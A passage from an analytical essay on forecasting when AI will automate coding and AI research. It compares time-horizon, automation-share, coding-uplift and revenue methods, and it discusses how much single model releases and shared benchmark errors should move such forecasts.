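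Newer results count against an early plateau. METR's series ran until Claude Mythos in May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian still describe the increase as exponential. But Ge and his co-authors also offered an explanation consistent with these results, in which the horizon is the product of a model's basic ability and its ability to reason, each with its own S-shaped curve. This product can look exponential as long as a new technique takes off when an older one levels off. If they are right, the trend will continue only if researchers keep finding new techniques, and a straight line through past results can't show whether they will.

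More data may not narrow the forecast quickly. The AI Futures Project said that another year of results should reduce the uncertainty on average, but could easily increase it. Results that pointed to later dates would spread the probability over more years.

### Better algorithms or a lower threshold

Even a perfectly measured score would leave a problem. Let C be the physical compute used to train a model, A the efficiency of its algorithms relative to a base year, and θ the threshold with that year's algorithms. The score is then

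S = F(log C + log A − log θ)

The response curve F rises with effective compute and reaches the milestone score when the sum in brackets is zero. A forecaster who knows F and C can work out log A − log θ from the score, but not A or θ separately. If algorithms were ten times as efficient and the threshold ten times as high, every score would be the same.

Suppose a forecaster believes that effective compute must grow by five orders of magnitude to reach the threshold for transformative AI, and expects it to grow by one order of magnitude a year. A year later, the forecaster estimates from a new model's score that 3.5 orders of magnitude remain instead of the expected four. The threshold may be half an order of magnitude lower than the forecaster thought, in which case growth is still one order of magnitude a year and the wait is 3.5 years. Or better algorithms may have raised growth to 1.5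 orders of magnitude a year. If that pace continues, the wait is about 2.3 years. If the extra growth came from a single breakthrough and growth returns to one order of magnitude a year, the wait is again 3.5 years.

Scores from several years can help tell these apart. If the threshold was always lower, earlier models should also have scored better than expected, while faster algorithmic progress makes the surprises grow from year to year. But the surprises would also grow if the response curve got steeper, because the yearly rise in the score is

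slope of F × (yearly growth of log C + yearly growth of log A)

Researchers can try to measure algorithmic progress separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes tracking either how much less compute developers need for the same capability or how much more capability they get from the same compute. In one comparison using the second method, the median gain was about 0.4 units a year on the paper's capability scale. Converting those units into an equivalent amount of compute again requires knowing the slope of the response curve.

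The separation may not be clean even in principle. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which would make A depend on C. They also found that the measured gain depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. A threshold of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms would then have no fixed equivalent with 2023 algorithms, because the conversion factor at 10³⁶ FLOP may be very different from the one researchers measured at 10²³ FLOP.

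The definition of effective compute adds some circularity because it depends on performance. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute is the compute that developers would need, using today's training process, to match the performance of another year's best models. The amount therefore depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a new training method improves time horizon as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but improves the score on a broad index only as much as a threefold increase would. The method adds one order of magnitude of effective compute on the first measure and about half of one on the second.

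The model's developers accept that effective compute cannot be defined without a measure of capability, and they now doubt that any single compute figure can determine capability. If a forecaster uses time horizons to estimate effective compute and then plots time horizons against it, the curve partly reproduces the time trend used to make the estimate. To avoid this, researchers need models that differ in compute but use the same algorithms.

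### Horizon growth and compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for such models to test a theory of how horizons depend on compute. They assume that a model's horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, so Y = F(AC). They also assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

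Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to be steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so algorithmic efficiency must grow at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

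Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and his co-authors infer that γ was constant too, which means every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of effective compute. This is the r = 1 case in the dispute about superexponential growth. If γ is constant, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

The theory leaves out researchers' labour, so it assumes that automated researchers can't speed up progress without more compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and his co-authors add human labour and find that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But that calculation assumes the research workforce keeps growing at its past rate, and it doesn't cover AI systems doing the research. In a later study of Anthropic, METR identified AI systems doing research as the likely cause of most of the company's acceleration.

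The researchers used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the developers had trained models of different sizes with nearly the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come mostly from compute. The researchers estimated most horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The largest models did somewhat worse than a straight line predicts, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, whereas larger models work best with more. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long.

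The line still seemed to flatten slightly at the top. A curve that allowed for this explained 97.2% of the variation and implied that successive doublings get harder, the opposite of what Kokotajlo expects. This is weak evidence against his view, since it comes from only two families of fairly short-horizon models. His argument is about what happens when AI approaches human performance on long projects, and neither family could do that.

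Whitfill and his co-authors then combined their formula with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. If the simple trend continues, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029. With the slowdown, it takes until 2033, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. The delays get longer if the response curve also flattens, going from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% success.

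The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth of horizons by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of physical compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. The result was about 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual estimate of threefold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement means little.

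The faster trend since 2024 makes the ambiguity easier to see. If horizons double every four months, physical compute grows fivefold a year and the slope is still 0.454, algorithms must be improving about 20-fold a year. If algorithms are still improving 3.5-fold a year, the slope must have risen to about 0.72. The table shows what each explanation implies for horizons from one hour to one working year.

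| | Algorithms improve faster | Response curve is steeper |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 20-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Slope of the response curve | 0.454 | 0.72 |
| Orders of magnitude to a one-year horizon | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Wait if physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Wait if that growth falls to twofold and algorithms keep their pace | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |

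The two explanations put the threshold almost three orders of magnitude apart, but they give the same date as long as growth continues unchanged. A forecaster who extrapolates the horizon trend over time therefore doesn't need to know which is right. The dates can differ only if the sources of growth change, and even then they may not. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill et al. assume, the wait under both explanations lengthens to about eight and a half years.

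## Inferring the threshold from automation, coding speed-up and revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, but it would have to do practically all coding tasks. Forecasters therefore have a clearer idea of where the trend has to end if they measure the share of the work AI can do, or how much faster it makes engineers. But these quantities are harder to measure than success on a fixed set of tasks, because people change what they work on as the tools improve.

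### An S-shaped curve for automation

Kwa built the simpler model that METR published in February 2026 around the automation share of AI research and development, meaning the fraction of its tasks that AI can do. He assumes that this share, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, E, increases:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

Here σ is the same function as in METR's curve for time horizons. Nobody has measured E₅₀, the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, or v, the steepness of the curve.

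The curve becomes a straight line if we use the logarithm of the odds:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)

The left side is 0 at 50% automation and about 4.6 at 99%. Kwa assumes, to be conservative, that the share approaches 100% without reaching it, so he forecasts the date of 99% automation.

Kwa put the automated share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, and 1/v at 1.5 to 4.2. He called these numbers educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute on the steepest curve (1/v = 1.5) and 67 times as much on the gentlest (1/v = 4.2). The two ranges give the following distances to 99% automation, in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

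| Share automated in January 2026 | Steep curve (1/v = 1.5) | Middle (1/v = 2.85) | Gentle curve (1/v = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

Kwa puts software efficiency growth at fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and compute growth at 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 1.11 orders of magnitude. If it kept growing at that rate, reaching 99% automation would take between 2.7 and 9.3 years.

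Most of that range comes from the slope. Starting at 50% instead of 25% shortens the distance by 0.7 to 2 orders of magnitude, while having the steep curve instead of the gentle one shortens it by 5 to 7. Even a perfect measurement of today's automation share would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. If the share were exactly 40%, 99% automation could still be 3.3 to 9.1 orders of magnitude away.

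In Kwa's full simulations, automation speeds up research, but software improvements also get harder to find and compute grows more slowly after 2029. His median for 99% automation is 2032, about a year later than the date implied by the midpoints of both ranges at constant growth. The date was most sensitive to the slope and to how quickly improvements get harder to find. He thought both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. He wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI had automated too little research before 2025 to allow much of a test.

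A forecaster needs two estimates of automation for the same set of tasks to find the slope, v, which is the change in the log odds divided by the change in ln E. Crox had only one estimate, 2.5% automation, and had to take the rest of the curve from Davidson.

### Two readings from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks assigned by staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

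If we treat these rates as automation shares, the log odds rose by 1.05 in seven months, or about 1.8 a year. Going from 46% to 99% requires a further rise of 4.76, so at that pace the share would reach 99% in about 32 months, in mid-2029. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, reaching 99% takes 3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and 1/v is about 1.4, slightly steeper than anything in Kwa's range.

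OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are a reason to distrust this date. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, and the same calculation puts it at 99% in 28 months. The projected rate for these tasks overtakes the rate for shorter ones at the end of 2027, when both are near 87%. After that, agents would be more reliable on the longer tasks, which is hard to believe. At least one of the slopes is probably wrong, even though both come from the same company and the same seven months.

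One likely reason is that the tasks changed. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. The extrapolation is very sensitive to this. If October's agents would have managed only 40% of the tasks that staff were delegating in March, the wait for a 99% success rate is 44 months instead of 32, and if they would have managed 35%, it is over five years. The bias could also go the other way, since people who come to trust an agent may start giving it harder jobs. Kwa suggested avoiding the problem by having older models attempt the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

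The length bands are also uncertain because they use estimates of human effort, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain and all of those were really failures, a reported success rate of 46% would drop to 37%.

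A success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't measure the share of AI research that AI can do. If researchers delegate half of their work, agents with a 46% success rate do 23% of the total, and even flawless agents could do only 50% until researchers delegated more. The half they keep is probably harder to automate. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement, though they said its coding agent had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

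An average success rate can hide large differences even among delegated tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. If the log-odds of success rise by 1.8 a year for both kinds of task, monitoring would reach 99% in 22 months and inference code in 38, so a project that needs both at that level would have to wait 38 months.

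### The same work at 0%, 26% and 90%

Anthropic's figures show how much the definition of "automated" matters. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

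In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. If we take February's figure as 1%, the log odds rose by 3.5 in six months, and extending that rise in a straight line gives 99% less than ten months after August. A lower figure for February would make the date earlier.

This line reaches its milestone almost two years before the one from OpenAI's data, but the milestone is weaker. In August, Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, led 26% of it, and did none of it with full autonomy. A forecaster could use any of these three figures as the automation share. The full-autonomy figure is the closest to an Automated Coder, but because it is zero, it gives no slope to extrapolate.

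Readings close to zero are a poor basis for extrapolation. On the log-odds scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a change as going from 50% to 91%. A small change in how generously Claude rates other Claude models could therefore produce much of the measured slope.

### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project made it the preferred way to set the compute threshold for the Automated Coder. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus one and assumes this excess grows exponentially.

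Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2x at the time of the update and would be 20x at the milestone, and that its excess over 1x would double every five months. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The 20x is a guess as well, but it doesn't affect the result much. Using 32x, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months. By comparison, changing the required time horizon from one month to 100 years adds about ten doublings of the horizon.

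This method is closely related to Kwa's. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people spend all their time on the rest, the work goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. The uplift minus one is then

1 ÷ (1 − f) − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f)

which is the odds of automation. So the excess grows exponentially whenever the log odds rise in a straight line, and the two methods extrapolate the same curve.

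We can therefore compare their slopes directly. With 13-fold growth in effective compute, Kwa's range for v means that the excess doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, and OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks imply 4.6 months. Kokotajlo stops at an uplift of 20x, which corresponds to 95% automation, while Kwa stops at 99%, which corresponds to 100x and takes another 2.4 doublings. The differences in slope and endpoint account for most of the gap between their dates.

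Some people doubt that any uplift figure can show where the Automated Coder threshold lies. A reader of the update asked how a company could use a speed-up of its human engineers to work out when to fire them all, since an AI that multiplies human output still produces nothing if there are no humans. Kwa's model never reaches 100% automation, so the objection holds there at every level of compute. The AI Futures Project avoids it by letting the automation curve level off above 100%, at 105% by default, so that at some point AI can do every coding task.

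Kwa found the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, and the choice of ceiling affects the predicted date. If AI can do half of the coding tasks now and the log odds rise at Kokotajlo's rate, a curve that levels off at 105% passes 100% after 22 months, while one that levels off at 101% takes 33 months.

### How much faster engineers are now

The calculation depends much more on present uplift than on uplift at the milestone, and people disagree about the present by a wide margin.

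| Uplift now | Source of the figure | Months to 20x if the excess doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's trial, newly recruited developers | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2x | METR's trial, returning developers | 33 | 23 |
| 1.67x | OpenAI staff survey | 24 | 17 |
| 1.75x | Greenblatt's guess for research engineering | 23 | 16 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
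| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | 13 | 9 |

The two lowest figures are the only ones from a controlled trial. METR (2026) recruited 57 experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. In an earlier study, from the first half of 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In the new study, which started in August 2025, AI cut the time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, equivalent to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

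METR considers the new results very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded hours were unreliable.

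The developers in the trial also weren't engineers at AI companies, who had better models by mid-2026. Kokotajlo uses the 1.04x speed-up only as something like a lower bound. Using it adds just 23 months to his forecast, because a speed-up whose excess over 1x is 25 times smaller is less than five doublings behind.

Below that, the calculation becomes unreliable. An uplift of 1.01x puts the milestone 54 months away and an uplift of exactly 1x puts it infinitely far away, but we can't distinguish between these cases from the trial's results.

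The highest figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and how it was tested. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. In a separate survey, only one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

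Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the question had been. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is as useful as making every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although people would never have done some of that work by hand. Using the first meaning, Greenblatt guessed with low confidence that the figure was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering.

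Greenblatt would tentatively move his median for the Automated Coder from 4 years away to 1.3 years away if he came to believe in a 4x speed-up of the first kind. Almost all of the change would come from thinking that AI was already closer to the milestone, rather than from expecting faster progress. Uplift, unlike chip prices, is therefore evidence about the threshold.

OpenAI's survey asked a more concrete question. The median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative was no agents, they value a team of 60 with agents as much as a team of 100 without, which implies an uplift of 1.67x. But this is the kind of uplift that compares AI with extra staff, and the trade was hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to give up any staff.

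In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey of Anthropic staff, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

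### How fast uplift is growing

Kokotajlo bases his doubling time on two Anthropic surveys. In the first, staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. About seven months later, the median for Mythos Preview was 4x. The uplift above 1x had grown from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months.

The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have had unusually large amounts of compute, in which case the jump could be temporary. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

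The two surveys are hard to compare because the first reported a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second reported a geometric mean for technical staff. The AI Futures Project argues that even if employees exaggerate, the trend is sound unless they exaggerate more than they used to. This holds if they overstate the uplift's excess over 1x by a constant factor, which cancels out, but not if they overstate the whole uplift. Near 1x, a small error in the uplift produces a proportionally large error in the excess. If both answers were 20% too high, for example, the true values were 1.04x and 3.3x, and the excess doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two.

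METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled allows a rough check that doesn't use surveys. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, AI alone sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.8. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving 2.2 times as fast.

Under the equation for software progress that Tadepalli used, Anthropic's staff would have to be working about 4.2 times as fast if research compute had otherwise stayed on trend, or 2.2 times as fast if compute had grown in step with their output. With a five-month doubling time, these figures put the milestone 13 to 20 months after October 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in the middle of the year would have grown to about 2.6x by October. That falls between 2.2x and 4.2x, but the range is too wide to confirm his estimate.

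### Revenue

In its other new method, the AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guesses what that revenue will be when the company first has an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index.

If the milestone required annual revenue of $1 trillion, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 21-fold from its May 2026 rate of $47 billion a year, which corresponds to 20 index points. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. If effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, the index rose 13 or 14 points per order of magnitude of effective compute, so the threshold would be about 1.5 orders of magnitude away. At $5 trillion, it would be 2.3 orders of magnitude away. A fivefold error in the revenue guess therefore moves the threshold by only 0.8 orders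 of magnitude, much less than Kwa's uncertainty about the slope does.

The growth rate is harder to determine. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue across the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, which raises the combined growth rate even if neither company speeds up.

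The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and uses five- to sevenfold growth. At sixfold growth, revenue reaches $1 trillion 20 months after May 2026, compared with 16 months at tenfold.

Revenue is money that customers pay, so it avoids the overly favorable answers that affect surveys. But it is only loosely connected to coding ability, because it also rises when a company shifts chips from research to serving customers or raises its margins. Todd expects prices to understate the value of AI because free models force them down. A company could also have an Automated Coder for months before selling it to anyone.

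### Three methods, similar dates

The AI Futures Project got quite similar dates for the Automated Coder from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Its forecasters each choose their own weights for combining the three estimates, and uplift gets the most weight. They favor it because they are less uncertain about the uplift needed at the milestone than about the horizon or revenue, and because they expect uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than horizons do. Time horizons, however, are easier to measure.

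Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement, which made him somewhat more confident because he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The update also says that he and his co-authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

The agreement could even be a warning that the methods share errors. If each method had an independent error with a standard deviation of two years, the three dates would fall within six months of one another only about 2% of the time. So if the dates are that close, either the methods are more accurate than that or they share some of their errors.

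The three methods could share errors. The same few people chose the required horizon, the uplift at the milestone and the revenue at the milestone, and someone who thinks the Automated Coder is near will tend to choose low values for all three. Each method also sets only the compute threshold, which the same model then converts into a date using one set of projections for compute and labour. One of the update's co-authors called those projections somewhat rough and noted that nobody had revised them since the previous December. If compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates are too early.

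The trends also share a cause, since better coding models lengthen time horizons, speed up engineers and bring in revenue. A model like Mythos Preview, which was ahead of trend, makes all three look faster. If its lead was temporary, all three will slow down together.

Three estimates with a pairwise correlation of ρ carry as much information as 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent ones, which is 1.25 when the correlation is 0.7. Averaging estimates from three methods with errors of two years each would reduce the error to 1.2 years if they were independent, but only to 1.8 years with that correlation.

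Kokotajlo also compared events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. By his group's measures, the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028, close to the other methods' estimates. But the scenario already contained his earlier opinion about how capable AI would have to be, so this comparison tests the growth rate but can't show whether he put the milestone in the right place.

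His co-authors made larger allowances for error. Lifland again allowed for undiscovered flaws in the model, because a similar adjustment to the model behind *AI 2027* had turned out well. The third forecaster's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

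## How far a single release should move a forecast

Forecasters often change their dates for transformative AI within days of a new model's release. How far they should move them depends on how much more or less likely the model's performance would be if the compute threshold for transformative AI were near than if it were distant. For a single release, the two probabilities are usually close.

We can work out how close with Kwa's S-shaped automation curve. Suppose AI can do 40% of AI research tasks today, and reaches 99% after three more orders of magnitude of effective compute if the threshold is near, or ten if it is distant. Either way, the log odds of automation have to rise by 5.0, from −0.4 to 4.6. That is 1.67 per order of magnitude if the threshold is near and 0.50 if it is distant.

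Suppose a company now releases a model with about 1.8 times as much effective compute (a quarter of an order of magnitude more). AI should then be able to do 50% of the tasks if the threshold is near and 43% if it is distant.

Suppose researchers measure the new share as x, and their error is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points. If N is the share that a near threshold predicts and D the share that a distant one predicts, the likelihood ratio in favour of the near threshold is

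exp([(x − D)² − (x − N)²] ÷ 2σ²)

When the measurement equals the near prediction, x − N is zero and x − D is about 7.2 points, so the ratio is exp(7.2² ÷ 200), or about 1.3.

A forecaster who began with even odds between the near and distant thresholds should now give the near one 57%. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, the near threshold is 2.7 years away and the distant one is 9 years away. The release therefore brings the expected date forward by about five months.

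Measurement error can easily outweigh an update of that size. Each extra ten percentage points in the measured share roughly doubles the ratio, so a result of 60% would favour the near threshold by 2.6 to 1, while a result of 40% would favour the distant one by 1.6 to 1. Even if the threshold is near, the measurement will favour the distant one 36% of the time.

### Why accumulated growth counts

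The predictions move further apart as compute grows. The table assumes that each result lands exactly on the near prediction.

| Growth in effective compute since today (orders of magnitude) | Near threshold predicts | Distant threshold predicts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a result favours the wrong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 43% | 1.3 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 46% | 2.8 | 24% |
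| 0.75 | 70% | 49% | 8.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 78% | 52% | 26 | 10% |

A forecaster who treated four releases as separate steps of a quarter of an order of magnitude, each with a ratio of 1.3, would get a combined ratio of only 2.9. Comparing the fourth model directly with today's 40% gives 26. The results differ because the logarithm of the ratio depends on the square of the gap between the predictions, and that gap is 3.5 times as wide after a full order of magnitude as after a quarter of one. It is therefore better to keep a fixed starting point and measure AI progress from there.

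At 13-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. A likelihood ratio of 26 would raise a probability of 50% to 96% and bring the expected date forward by almost three years.

That figure is generous because it assumes that the forecaster knows today's share exactly and that the two thresholds are unusually far apart. If the 40% has its own independent error of 10 points, the ratio of 26 falls to roughly 5, and the 1.3 to about 1.1. Many real disagreements are closer to a choice between three and five orders of magnitude, where the ratio would be 1.1 after a quarter of an order of magnitude and 2.5 after a whole one.

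### Releases that share an error

Multiplying all four ratios in the table gives about 820, which is the correct combined ratio if the four measurements have independent errors. But suppose the same benchmark produced all of them and has a constant bias. If the standard deviation is 8 points for the bias and 6 points for the remaining error in each measurement, the total error for a single model still has a standard deviation of 10 points, but the combined ratio is about 100.

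The loss is greater when the models come out together. Suppose three companies each release a model half an order of magnitude ahead of today's best, and all three match the near prediction. Multiplying the three ratios of 2.8 together gives 23. With the same shared bias, the correct ratio is 3.9, and no number of additional models at that level of compute could raise it above about 5. Testing only one of the models, but on a second benchmark with unrelated errors of the same size, would give 8.

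A bias that grows as models improve can look just like a steep response curve, because it doesn't cancel out when a forecaster looks at the change from one model to the next, as a constant bias would.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

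Human evaluation is expensive, so the index's developers tried an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how they tuned the judge on four earlier models until it matched the combined human result of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

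Averaging the two models' results would not have reduced the error, even though the models came from different companies. Comparing them with older models would have made things worse, because the judge was accurate on the older ones. On the log-odds scale, GPT-5.5's improvement over the earlier group would have looked almost three times as large as it was.

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. But checking a project properly means opening the files in professional software, which AI still does badly. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model alongside a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. A judge that never opened the 3D model would miss the difference between the two.

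Benchmarks can also mislead as a group. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts while AI's effects on the economy stayed small. If most benchmarks share the same weakness, good results on ten may be little more evidence than good results on two.

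### When progress stays on trend

If a forecaster has fitted both a near and a distant threshold to the same past trend, they should expect the next model to land on that trend under either one. An on-trend result then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two. The result can still matter to someone who thought the trend was about to break.

Suppose AI progress could speed up, stay on trend or stall. The chance of reaching some milestone by a given year is 80% if progress speeds up, 20% if it stays on trend and zero if it stalls. The chance of seeing an on-trend release is 60% if progress stays on trend and 20% in each of the other two cases.

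The same on-trend release can correctly lower one person's forecast and raise another's. An optimist who gives 50% to a speed-up, 45% to the trend and 5% to a stall starts with a 49% chance of reaching the milestone in time, which falls to 35% after the release. A sceptic who gives 5% to a speed-up, 45% to the trend and 50% to a stall starts at 13% and rises to 16%.

Greenblatt was closer to the optimist when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. At the start of that year, he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by GPT-5's release. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this hadn't happened. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, but even the faster rate might have reflected a one-time jump from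 OpenAI's o3 model. He also updated his probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development.

| Date of full automation | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt's odds of automation before 2029 fell by a factor of 1.9, but the odds of 2029 to 2032 against 2033 or later changed by an implied factor of only 1.09. The year's progress was evidence against the fastest scenarios, but it was almost no evidence about whether automation would otherwise take six years or sixteen.

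His reasoning shows why the probability of the earliest dates fell most. He thought full automation before 2029 would probably require AI to complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. For that to happen, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double every 170 days. He thought getting from there to automating research engineering would probably take more than a year, and he allowed another three to eighteen months for the rest of AI research.

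Greenblatt also noted that progress hadn't levelled off soon after GPT-4, which let him extrapolate the trend with more confidence. He thought this was a reasonable argument for raising the probability of automation by 2033, but that the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, GPT-5. OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, which it could sell cheaply. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. If so, its effective compute may have been only a little higher, and we wouldn't have expected a big improvement under either threshold.

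In the worked example, a measured share of 50% favours the near threshold by about 1.3 to 1 if the new model is a quarter of an order of magnitude ahead. If the model is a full order of magnitude ahead, the same share favours the distant threshold by 48 to 1.

Greenblatt based his update on most of a year's progress and several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, not just on GPT-5. Part of the update may still have been premature, because the fast trend in time horizons continued into 2026.

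### How three forecasters expected to update

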